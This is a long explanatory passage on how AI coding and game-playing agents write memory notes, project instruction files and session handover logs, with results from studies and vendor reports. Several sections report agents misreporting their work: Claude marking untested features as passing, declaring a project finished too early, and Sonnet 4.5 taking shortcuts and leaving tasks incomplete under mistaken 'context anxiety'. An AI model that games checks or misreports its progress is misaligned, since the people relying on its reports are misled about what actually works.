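Sonnet 3.5's notes resemble a transcript because they record information much as the model received it. A distilled note records a conclusion the model drew, often with when it applies and what to do. A later session that reads that Weedle has poison still has to work out how to fight one, whereas the Bellsprout note gives the move to use and when to use it. Transcript-like notes also tend to accumulate because every conversation provides more text to copy, while a lesson from several failures can fit on one line.

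A distilled note can be specific. The note about the wall applies to a single row on one floor, but a model can't easily learn that detail without testing the wall, and retesting it would take many steps. The facts about Caterpie and Weedle apply throughout the game, but they appear in many guides, so the model had probably learned them in training. By the yardstick, the wall note has a small p and a large b, while the note about Caterpie and Weedle has a b close to zero.

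Distillation discards the evidence for a conclusion. Opus 4.6 marked the wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" but didn't record in the note how it tested each position. If the model had misread its own location, a later session couldn't discover this from the note. A log of the attempts would be longer and less convenient, but that session could check it.

The comparison doesn't show how much the better notes contributed to the three badges. Opus 4.6 is a much newer model and probably better at planning and understanding the game. Good notes may have helped it advance, but advancing also gave it better material for notes. Caterpie and Weedle appear early in the game, and a model stuck in the second town has no mazes or gym battles to learn from.

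Better vision alone can greatly improve how well a model plays Pokémon. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. Anthropic presented the result as evidence of better vision rather than better memory.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting both models from the same saved game and giving each one its own notes in some runs and the other model's notes in others. If Sonnet 3.5 got much further with Opus 4.6's notes, that would show that the content of the notes matters. If it still got stuck, its main problem would be acting on the notes or playing the game itself.

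### Tests of newer models

Anthropic's test of Fable 5 on Slay the Spire comes closer to isolating the effect of memory, because it compared performance with and without persistent files. In this card game, a player who loses starts again from the beginning, so lessons from one attempt can help in the next. Anthropic found that the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

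Comparing each model's gain from memory partly controls for Fable 5 being the better player to begin with. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of games or the size of either gain, so a threefold difference could mean an improvement of 30% rather than 10%, or of 3% rather than 1%. The test also measures note-writing and note use together, so Fable 5 may have written better notes, or it may have made better use of notes that were no better than Opus 4.8's.

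Martin reports a similar trend on Continued Learning Bench, an open-source benchmark. In the task he used, a model answers a series of questions about a database and can write notes between them, so earlier notes can improve later answers, as they could in real use. Stronger models scored higher. He thinks the main difference is that stronger models distill what they learn into notes that will also apply to future sessions, while weaker models record specific facts.

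This agrees with the Pokémon example but isn't independent confirmation, since Martin also wrote *Agent Harness Design*. (He uses "tactical" for the later models' useful notes in the post, but for Sonnet 3.5's poor ones in the talk.) Stronger models are probably also better at querying databases, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better notes.

In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic also says that its latest models write more comprehensive and better organised notes and are "more discerning about what to remember". It says that Opus 4.7 is better at using file-based memory and remembers important notes across long, multi-session work. These claims are plausible, but they come from product announcements. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a newer model, covers coding, science and office work but doesn't compare results with and without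 memory files.

### When Claude writes down a mistake

In Martin's most useful example for judging the effect of notes, memory did harm. While playing Pokémon, Claude wrote an incorrect note about a location. In all five later runs that used the uncorrected notes, it relied on the error, misjudged where it was, and fell through a trapdoor that sent it back. Without any memory, Claude stayed roughly where it was. After a separate process corrected the note, Claude avoided the trapdoor and moved on to the next area.

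The notes are much more likely to explain the differences in progress here than in the comparison between Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6. The five identical failures also suggest that Claude trusted what it had written and didn't check it against the game. But Martin played many games to find this case, and he called it anecdotal. The case shows that one wrong note can cause the same failure repeatedly, but it doesn't show how often Claude writes such notes.

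Martin says notes written during a task can be poor because Claude may record something false, or something that helps with the current task but not with future ones, which he calls "locally optimal, but not globally optimal". Anthropic addresses this with a process it calls dreaming, which reviews the notes after the sessions have ended. The company announced dreaming at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is for Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness and runs the agents on its own infrastructure.

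Dreaming runs on a schedule and reads the memory files and the records of past sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it looks for patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares. It then reorganises the notes, either automatically or after a developer has reviewed the changes. In Martin's example, the records of several falls provided evidence that Claude didn't have when it first wrote the note. Session records could also reveal that a note is missing, if several sessions had to work out the same fact.

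Customers' figures are difficult to interpret. Anthropic says that after Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, began using dreaming, task completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have completed no more than about 17% of those tasks before. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, reported that agents with memory made 97% fewer errors on their first attempt. Anthropic doesn't say how Rakuten measured this or what else changed at the same time.

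Claude Code may have had a similar process in development. In March 2026, Tessl, a software company, wrote that users had found a switch for "auto dream" in Claude Code's memory menu. Users reported that auto dream ran in the background after several sessions and merged or reorganised old notes. It wasn't an official feature at the time, and Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation for auto memory doesn't mention background consolidation.

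That documentation describes a simpler form of maintenance. When the index approaches its limit of 200 lines or 25 KB, Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten it by merging entries and dropping stale ones. A short index doesn't trigger the reminder, even if it contains a wrong note. Anthropic also says that Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until Claude or the user removes them. Once a transcript is deleted, Claude can still check a note about the code against the repository, but it may have no record of the conversation behind a note about what the user wanted.

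## Do project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md help coding agents?

Project instruction files are easier to test than memory folders because researchers can run a coding agent on the same task with and without the file. So far, the files have had little measurable effect on agents' success. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found that developers' own files raised success by about 2 percentage points, while model-written files lowered it by about as much. Either change could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the work more expensive. The benefit was probably small because much of the text repeats what an agent can find in the repository. But the tests also did little to measure whether the files helped agents follow conventions that aren't documented elsewhere in the repository.

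### How an agent finds and loads the files

Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above that. It joins the files together, with the most general first. For example, a user who starts it in shop/payments gets the instructions for the whole shop, followed by those for payments. Claude Code loads a subfolder's own file only when Claude reads something in that subfolder. An organisation can also install a file for everyone who uses a machine, and users can keep private files for one project or for all their projects.

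The model receives both the general and the specific instruction files, even when they conflict. If the shop's file specifies tabs and the payments file specifies spaces, only their order suggests which one the model should follow.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar procedure for the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex starts at the project's top folder and works down to the current one, adding at most one instruction file from each folder. By default it stops adding files when they total 32 KiB. A long general file can therefore leave no room for the specific file for the folder where the user is working.

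In June 2026, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md. Anthropic told users who already had an AGENTS.md to create a CLAUDE.md that imports it. Newer versions can read AGENTS.md directly, though not in every setup.

### Why Anthropic advises short files

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because a longer file takes up more context and Claude follows it less reliably. Claude Code still loads a longer file in full, whereas it cuts off the auto memory index at its limit. Moving text into imported files doesn't save context, since Claude Code loads those at the start too. Users can save context by putting a rule for certain files, such as those in src/api, into a separate rule file that loads only when Claude reads a matching file.

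The documentation gives no measurements to support the 200-line target. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and the agent's success or costs, but they didn't test whether agents follow individual instructions less often when the file is longer. Anthropic also recommends headings and bullet points. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites McMillan's study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, which found that a file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance.

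Shortening the main file is risky if the agent has to decide for itself when to open the rest. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites another experiment in which agents that received no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

An agent may not follow a rule in its instruction file, because the rule is only loaded as context. Enforcing rules outside the model can greatly increase compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a tool that turns AGENTS.md rules into external checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

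### What a model writes with /init

In Claude Code, the command /init drafts a project's first CLAUDE.md. Claude examines the codebase and records the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. It also takes relevant text from an existing AGENTS.md or other tools' instruction files. If the project already has a CLAUDE.md, Claude suggests improvements instead of replacing it. Anthropic tells users to refine the draft with instructions that Claude "wouldn't discover on its own".

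A draft generated by /init is a note, since a model writes it for later sessions. But the model usually hasn't worked on a task in the project yet, so it has no failed attempts or user corrections to learn from. It draws mainly on the repository, which later sessions can also read. Claude Code's newer rule for auto memory is to skip anything Claude can derive from the code, which would exclude much of a typical /init draft. The draft could still be useful if reading it took less work than searching the repository again.

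An instruction file in a repository may mix a model's draft with people's additions, and usually nothing marks who wrote which lines. Gloaguen and colleagues checked this for the developers' files in their study and found them clearly different from the models' drafts. The developers' files were shorter, and an AI-text detector was significantly less likely to flag them. Some developers may still have had help from a model.

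### What the files in public repositories contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories, including files for the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The median CLAUDE.md had 485 words, and the median AGENTS.md about 336. Two people labelled the contents of 332 files, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected about a fifth of the labels.

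| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as the use of version control | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

An agent can often work out the architecture by reading the code. It would have more trouble inferring a security rule such as "never write customers' email addresses to the log", because code that follows the rule has no line that logs an address. Some of the most common topics in instruction files, such as architecture, are therefore easy to rediscover, while topics that could hold less visible rules, such as security, are rare.

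Like other surveys of existing notes, this one can't show that developers wrote too little about security. A project may enforce its security rules through permission settings or automated checks, or keep them in a separate document.

Developers add more to these files than they remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 67% of the CLAUDE.md files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median update to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three tools. The researchers also read 100 later commits across the three tools and found new instructions in 66 and deletions in 19.

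A file that grows this way can keep instructions after the code has changed, and agents may then follow the file over the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a one-sentence fix for this problem. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, adding one sentence raised the share of agents' choices that favoured the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A short instruction can therefore strongly affect behaviour, so the small effects on task success in other tests don't mean that agents ignore the files.

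### The test with four models

Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents a description of a bug or a new feature and a copy of the repository from before its developers made the change. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open model of about 30 billion parameters. Each combination of agent and model attempted every task once under each condition.

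Some tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had instruction files written by their developers, so the researchers compared runs without a file to runs with a model-written one. Each agent's model wrote the file using the method the agent's developer recommended, such as /init.

To test files written by developers as well, the researchers built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that already had such files. They first called it AGENTBENCH and later CTXBENCH. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved.

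| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, instruction files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, while files written by models lowered it by 1.8. On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered it by 0.5 points. Gloaguen and colleagues found that neither kind of file had a statistically significant overall effect. Each model's score has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty.

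The averages also depend heavily on single models. Without Qwen, the gain from developers' files would be only 0.5 points. Without Claude Code, model-written files would show a gain of 0.2 points instead of a loss. The data don't support a general claim that model-written files make agents fail.

Reports of this study give different numbers, probably because the paper itself did. The introduction to its February 2026 version gave a 4% increase for developers' files and a 3% decrease for model-written ones. These figures match the table if they are relative changes, since 2.4 points is about 4% of 59.6 and 1.8 points is about 3%. That version's abstract also said that the files tend to reduce success, while the revised version concludes that they don't improve performance.

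The increase in cost is better established. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, though the increase varied widely. The cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with GPT-5.2, but by about a cent with GPT-5.1 mini.

### Why the files made work more expensive

Agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more of the repository, and read and wrote more files. They also followed specific instructions. For example, they used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Failure to follow the files therefore probably doesn't explain their small effect on success.

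Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model remove one topic at a time from the model-written files, then reran GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions about testing reduced the cost by 21% on the new benchmark and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, without a significant change in success. A note's cost therefore depends on the work it causes as well as its length. "Run the full test suite after every change" is about ten tokens long, but following it may use thousands. The r in the first section's yardstick has to include that work.

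A model that judged the drafts found an overview of the repository in all of Sonnet 4.5's drafts, 99% of GPT-5.2's and 95% of Qwen's, but only 36% of GPT-5.1 mini's. Eight of the twelve files written by developers also had one.

Instruction files didn't meaningfully help agents find the right code sooner, although an overview should make this easier. The researchers counted the steps before an agent first opened or changed a file that the real developers had modified for the same task. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it even though the text was already in its context.

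The overviews may have helped. When the researchers removed them from the drafts, GPT-5.2's success rate on the new benchmark fell from 68.1% to 62.3%. That drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and on SWE-bench Lite the rate changed by only 0.2 points.

### A smaller test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a similar experiment with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.5. The tasks came from three Python projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted the same 15 plus two more, each three times under three conditions: no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of wiki pages to consult as needed.

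The 288 runs showed no measurable effect on correctness. Across both agents, each condition had 96 runs, of which 54 passed without a file, 54 with AGENTS.md, and 52 with the wiki. Claude Code passed one more run with AGENTS.md than without a file, and Codex passed one fewer.

Khatri estimates that any difference between the conditions is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are uncertain, because a simulation of the same design detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point effect reliably, so a gain of 2.4 points, like the one in the larger study, would be too small for this experiment to detect.

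Task difficulty made the problem worse. On most tasks, an agent either always passed or always failed, regardless of what it had read, so there were few tasks where a file could change the result. Both studies also include the same project, a compiler called opshin. The smaller study is therefore weak as independent confirmation.

Khatri examined four tasks in which the agent's code failed only a few tests, and judged that none of the failures came from a missing fact that AGENTS.md could have supplied. One task required the program to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but applied it incorrectly.

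Both agents then attempted two of these tasks again under all three conditions, and the file never turned a failing task into a passing one. These few cases suggest that the agents mainly struggled to write correct code, and even an accurate, relevant note about the project can help little with that.

### How a file can save time without improving the result

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues measured time and tokens, not correctness. They had Codex recreate 124 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The median run took 70.3 seconds with the file and 98.6 without it, a 28.64% reduction. Median output tokens fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440, while median input tokens rose slightly.

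The researchers looked at 50 results to make sure Codex had made a serious attempt, but they didn't test whether the code worked. Codex may have finished sooner because it found the right place faster or because it checked its work less thoroughly.

A benchmark that scores only correctness can miss the work that an instruction file saves. An agent without a note about a build flag would still complete its task after some failed attempts, so the benchmark would record a pass either way.

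Khatri found a possible example of a useful line in opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the wiki, which held the same text for this project. Average time fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it. However, the comparison covered only five tasks, the difference in time wasn't statistically significant, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. Codex showed no such saving. The warning still plausibly helps, because an agent without it would have to run the slow tests to learn how long they take.

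An instruction file can also make a run longer without changing its result. If an agent has already written correct code, an instruction to run more tests only adds time and cost. In another task, those tests could reveal a mistake, so the instruction's value depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that the tests would catch.

These examples show how speed and correctness can differ, but not why the agents did less work in one study and more in another. Khatri suggests the results may conflict because one study tested Codex and the other tested Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex. In their study, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working out what to do) when it had developers' files. Lulla and colleagues found that a related model, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced less output with instruction files.

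The difference more plausibly comes from the tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, from projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' new benchmark, the average change was 119 lines and the longest almost 2,000. A good description may save more effort on a small task, where finding the code to change is much of the work. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

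### Why redundancy is the best-supported explanation

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files are redundant with a project's other documentation. After the models had written their instruction files as usual, the researchers deleted the documentation folder, the example code and all other Markdown files, then ran the agents again, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Without the other documentation, model-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than developers' files.

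The model-written files helped in this case because they were the only documentation left. An overview that repeats the README has almost no benefit in a repository that still has the README, but it is useful in one that doesn't.

Other explanations tested in the study had less support. Neither a file's length nor any single topic in it clearly affected success. Files written by stronger models improved weaker models' results by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but worsened them by 3% on the new benchmark. Changing the prompt used to generate the file didn't consistently help either.

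Redundancy is the best-supported cause of low-value text in these files, but the evidence is limited because the 2.7% gain is small and comes from three models. The test also differs from work in a project that never had documentation. The models had read the documentation before the researchers deleted it, so their files could preserve its contents. In a repository with only code, /init could summarise only the code, which the agent could read directly in a later session.

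### Conventions that the benchmarks leave out

Arguably, these benchmarks rarely test the information that makes instruction files most useful. Anthropic advises users to add a line to the file when Claude repeats a mistake, or when they type the same correction they typed last session. The benchmark agents had no user to correct them, so the benchmarks couldn't measure whether a file saves users from repeating instructions.

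The tests also mainly check requirements that the task description already states. Gloaguen and colleagues edited the tests for 25 of their 138 tasks so that passing didn't require details missing from the description, such as the exact wording of an error message. This made the benchmark fairer to agents without an instruction file, but it also meant agents could ignore many of the project's unwritten preferences and still pass.

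The descriptions were unusually helpful too. A model wrote them from the developers' finished changes, with instructions to give precise specifications without revealing the solution. Rewriting SWE-bench Lite's descriptions in the same way raised two models' success without an instruction file by 14 and 17 points. A one-sentence request to a coding agent leaves out more of the information that an instruction file could supply.

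This scoring can miss benefits such as the agents' use of uv. If a project's developers want everyone to use uv, an agent that follows their file helps them, even if another package manager would also have passed the tests. The programming language may also matter. Both correctness studies used Python, which is common in training data, so the models may already have known its conventions. They might need a file to learn the conventions of a less common language.

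This reply shows that the average results could hide a benefit, but not how large it is. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites one evaluation in which rules files improved task success and others that found no difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a null result can also occur when helpful and harmful effects cancel out. It recommends that teams compare results with and without the file on their own work, including tasks that involve unusual local constraints.

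Researchers would have to choose such tasks deliberately. If a convention matters in one task out of fifty, a random sample of 17 tasks has a 71% chance of containing none where it matters. Even if the instruction prevented a serious mistake every time it applied, the study would probably find no benefit.

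## How do long-running coding agents hand work to the next session?

Long-running coding agents hand over work through files in the project: a list of what remains, a log of what earlier sessions did, and the code's version history. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes the pattern in the most detail. The first session writes the files, and each later session reads them, builds one feature and updates them. Anthropic and other developers report that this works, but their reports don't separate the effect of the log from that of the other files. One company found that when a model wrote handover notes without being asked, it left out important details.

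### The failures behind the design

Anthropic gives the example of asking an agent to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat site, over many context windows. Given only that short request, even Claude Opus 4.5 did not build a production-quality app, although the harness compacted the model's context as it worked.

Claude often tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the app to run again. Compaction didn't fully solve this, because the summaries didn't always include clear instructions.

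A different failure came later in a project, when the agent in a new session would see that many features worked and declare the job done. The code doesn't show which planned features are still unbuilt, so an agent that relies on the code alone can easily make this mistake. It needs a record of the features people wanted, such as a search box, to notice that one is missing.

Anthropic's harness gives each session one feature to work on and a written list of all the others. It also instructs the session to leave the code in a "clean state", with no major bugs and enough documentation for a developer to start on something new without tidying up first. If a session writes its log entry last, working on a single feature also makes it less likely to run out of context before writing the entry.

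### What the first session leaves behind

Anthropic calls the model in the first session the "initializer agent" and in later sessions the "coding agent". Both are the same system with different starting prompts, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025). For the claude.ai clone, the initializer expanded the request into more than 200 features and set up four things for later sessions.

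| File or record | What it contains | What later sessions do with it |
|---|---|---|
| init.sh | Commands that start the app | Run it instead of working out how to start the app |
| Feature list | Each required feature, with steps for testing it and a pass mark | Choose one unfinished feature, and change its mark after testing |
| claude-progress.txt | A log of earlier sessions' work | Read it at the start and add to it at the end |
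| Git history | Saved versions of the code, with short descriptions | Read the recent ones, and go back to one if a change goes wrong |

The setup script is the easiest of these to justify by the first section's criterion. Every session needs to start the app, so p is close to 1, and running the script uses a few tokens.

### One handover, step by step

The following example is invented, but it keeps to Anthropic's format. Session 46 of the chat project has to let users rename a conversation. The feature list contains this entry:

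```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A user can rename a conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Choose Rename from the conversation's menu",
    "Type a new name and press Enter",
    "Reload the page and look for the new name"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The session writes the code and follows the steps in a browser. After the reload, the old name comes back. The session fixes this, repeats the test, changes `false` to `true`, and commits the code. It then adds an entry to claude-progress.txt:

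```text
Session 46
Done: users can rename conversations. Tested in the browser.
Tried: updating the sidebar from the page's own copy of the list.
  The old name returned on reload, so it now reads the database.
Known problem: very long names cover the Delete button.
Status: 45 of 200 features pass.
Next: let users delete a conversation.
```

Each new session starts with an empty context and follows a routine set out in Anthropic's prompt, which ZhiKe AI summarises in *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*. The agent checks which folder it is in, reads the log and recent commits, and picks the most important unfinished feature from the feature list. Before writing any code, it runs init.sh, opens a new chat in the browser, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives. If no reply arrives, the agent repairs the app first, because new code would make the fault harder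 to find.

Session 47 could find much of the log entry's information elsewhere. The commit describes the rename feature, and the feature list shows how many features pass. Only the log records the failed attempt and the problem with long names. The list marks the rename feature as finished because it passes all its steps, and the final code contains nothing from the discarded version. If session 46 had left out the line about long names, session 47 might have built a delete function that some users couldn't reach.

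### Failed attempts and growing logs

Anthropic calls failed approaches the most important thing to log during long runs of scientific computing, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. Its sample entry records the method Claude tried, why it failed, and the method that replaced it. The first method failed because the system of equations was "stiff", meaning that its quantities change at such different speeds that some numerical methods become very slow. Recording the reason helps a session working on other equations judge whether the same problem will arise.

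A log takes more and more tokens to read if sessions only add to it. Suppose 200 coding sessions each read the whole log and then add 100 tokens. The last session reads 19,900 tokens, and together the sessions read almost 2 million. If each read only the latest ten entries, the total would be under 200,000.

The developer Swanson (2026) published a coding prompt that closely follows Anthropic's pattern. It has the agent read only the latest 20 Git commits but the whole progress file. Shortening that file would save tokens but could hide an old warning that still matters. In the example, a ten-entry limit would drop the note about long names starting in session 57, even if nobody had fixed the problem.

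In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, recommend keeping a timestamped log of attempts, bugs and fixes, and a separate description of the repository that agents keep up to date. If agents moved unresolved warnings from the log into the description, they could safely stop reading old log entries. But the description, like many instruction files, could repeat what agents can already find in the repository.

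### Why the feature list uses JSON

Anthropic chose JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field, for the feature list because Claude was less likely to change or delete entries improperly than in Markdown, a format for ordinary documents. Anthropic's post gives no counts. A plausible reason is that changing one JSON value leaves the rest in place, while models often rewrite a whole Markdown document. JSON also makes it easy to enforce the rule that only the "passes" field may change, because a short program can compare the list before and after a session and reject any other edit. The write-up of Prabaker and Wilson's talk notes that the format doesn't prevent bad edits by itself.

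Sessions may change only the pass mark because the rest of the entry defines what counts as finished. If session 46 could edit the steps, it could delete the one about reloading the page and then correctly mark the feature as passing. Anthropic tells Claude in its prompt that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

A fixed list also preserves the first session's mistakes. Wilson said the initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Those later sessions may have more information about the project than the session that planned it, but they aren't allowed to change the plan. In a later harness, Anthropic had a planning agent describe the product in broad terms and left the technical details to the agents that built it.

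A feature marked as passing may not work. Claude sometimes marked a feature as complete after checking only the server, without noticing that it didn't work for a user. Anthropic says testing improved dramatically when it told Claude to use browser automation to click and type in the app. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

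Marking a broken feature as passing usually does more harm than failing to mark a finished one, because later sessions have no reason to choose the broken feature again. If session 46 finishes a feature but doesn't mark it as passing, a later session only loses a little time testing it.

Swanson's version protects the list more strictly. The agent can't open the list and can only work with it through seven commands, none of which deletes a feature or edits its steps. One command returns up to three random passing features for the session to retest. Suppose 45 features are marked as passing and one of them is broken. A session that tests three at random has a 1 in 15 chance of finding it. If each session adds one more passing feature, the chance that any session has found the broken one reaches 50% after about 11 sessions.

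The same prompt instructs the agent to immediately mark a broken feature as failing, but none of the seven permitted commands is meant for that. Restricting what a session can write prevents some bad entries but can also prevent corrections.

### Notes that a model wrote unprompted

Anthropic's harness tells Claude when to write notes and roughly what to include. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes what one model did without such instructions. In September 2025, engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Sonnet 4.5 treated the project's files as its memory. It often wrote summaries in files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md, both for the user and for its own later reference. It didn't put these notes in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents load automatically, so a later session would have had to find and open the summary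 files.

The model wrote more of these notes as it neared the end of its context window, and more summary text when the window was shorter. Sometimes it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

Cognition hoped the notes could replace part of Devin's memory system. When Devin relied on them without Cognition's compaction and summaries, it performed worse and lacked specific knowledge it needed. Some notes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Cognition concluded that the model couldn't identify gaps in its information or predict what it might need later.

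These are one company's observations, and Cognition didn't publish data on the notes, such as how many tasks it compared, how much worse Devin did, or how often a summary was longer than the work. The company was enthusiastic about Sonnet 4.5 overall and had reason to want the notes to work, since they would have saved it engineering effort. But it was comparing them with its own memory system, which it had presumably tuned for a long time, so a less developed product might have gained from the same notes.

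The account describes a model whose files included unnecessary detail but left out needed information. A long summary can use thousands of tokens on work that the code already makes clear and still omit a requirement from the user's message. Asking for shorter notes would save tokens without restoring that requirement, and even longer notes might only add more unnecessary detail.

The harness can avoid paraphrasing the task more simply, by saving the user's request word for word. Swanson's prompt tells the agent to read the original specification before the progress notes in every session. The later harness that Prabaker and Wilson describe regularly inserts the specification into the agents' sessions. The model's notes then need to cover only what happened during the work, such as failed attempts and open problems. Cognition thought prompting could very likely improve the notes too.

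### Context anxiety

Cognition also reported that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to estimate that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave very precise figures. Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing too soon.

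As another remedy, Cognition switched on a context window of 1 million tokens but let Devin use only 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. Context rot, the decline in recall as text accumulates, can't easily explain the difference, because the limit on accumulated text was the same as in an ordinary 200,000-token window. The behaviour apparently depended on how much room the model estimated it had left.

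In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that compaction alone hadn't been enough in its own harness for Sonnet 4.5, because a model that continues from a shortened history can still rush to finish. The harness instead cleared the whole context and started a new session with a handover file containing the current state and next steps. In 2025, handover files therefore let developers end a session before the model began to hurry, as well as carry work past the context window's limit.

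Anthropic's March post says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" context anxiety, and its later post on Managed Agents says that the behaviour was gone in that model and the resets had become "dead weight". In his talk, Prabaker placed the change one model later, at Opus 4.6. Either way, context anxiety is a documented problem of an earlier Claude model and shouldn't be assumed in newer ones.

Agents can still stop too early for other reasons. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) relays a report from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, that an Opus model (version not given) tended to stop early and take shortcuts in long autonomous work. Cursor preferred a GPT model for that role. A model may stop because it wrongly judges the work complete, regardless of how much context it has left. A feature list helps with that mistake, but a larger context window wouldn't.

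After dropping the resets, Anthropic ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker reported that Opus 4.6 worked coherently for two hours without being given features one at a time. The agents still kept their shared files on disk. According to the write-up of the talk, compaction summaries lose information and can drift. A summary inside one session also does little to help a developer who returns to the project a week later with a different model.

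### How other developers hand work over

The "Ralph loop", a technique that Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised, needs little more than a short script. As Osmani describes it, the script picks an unfinished task from a file such as prd.json, builds a prompt, calls the agent and runs the tests. It then adds the result to progress.txt, updates the task list and starts again. Because writing to the log is a fixed step in the loop, whether an entry gets made doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although what it contains still does.

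A version of the loop for Claude Code uses compaction to keep a single session going. If Claude tries to stop before the task is complete, a hook makes it continue, up to a maximum number of rounds. This version needs fewer handovers but relies more on compaction summaries.

Anthropic used similar files for a scientific project in which Opus 4.6 spent a few days writing a Boltzmann solver, a program that physicists use to model the early universe. According to Osmani, CLAUDE.md held a plan that Claude revised as it learned, and CHANGELOG.md served as its lab notes. Anthropic also had Claude keep running tests that compared its results with those of an established program. A later session could rerun these tests instead of relying on an earlier session's claim that the code was correct.

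Cursor found shared files harder to use when many agents worked at once. In its first design, agents of equal rank locked shared files while writing to them. The locks slowed everything down, and the agents became cautious, favoring small changes over larger ones. Removing the locks ended the delays but didn't fix the poor coordination. Cursor's next design gave the agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers carry them out without coordinating with each other, and judges decide when a round of work is finished. A worker in this system needs a clear task more than a project history, so the planner's instructions largely replace the progress file that a single agent would use.

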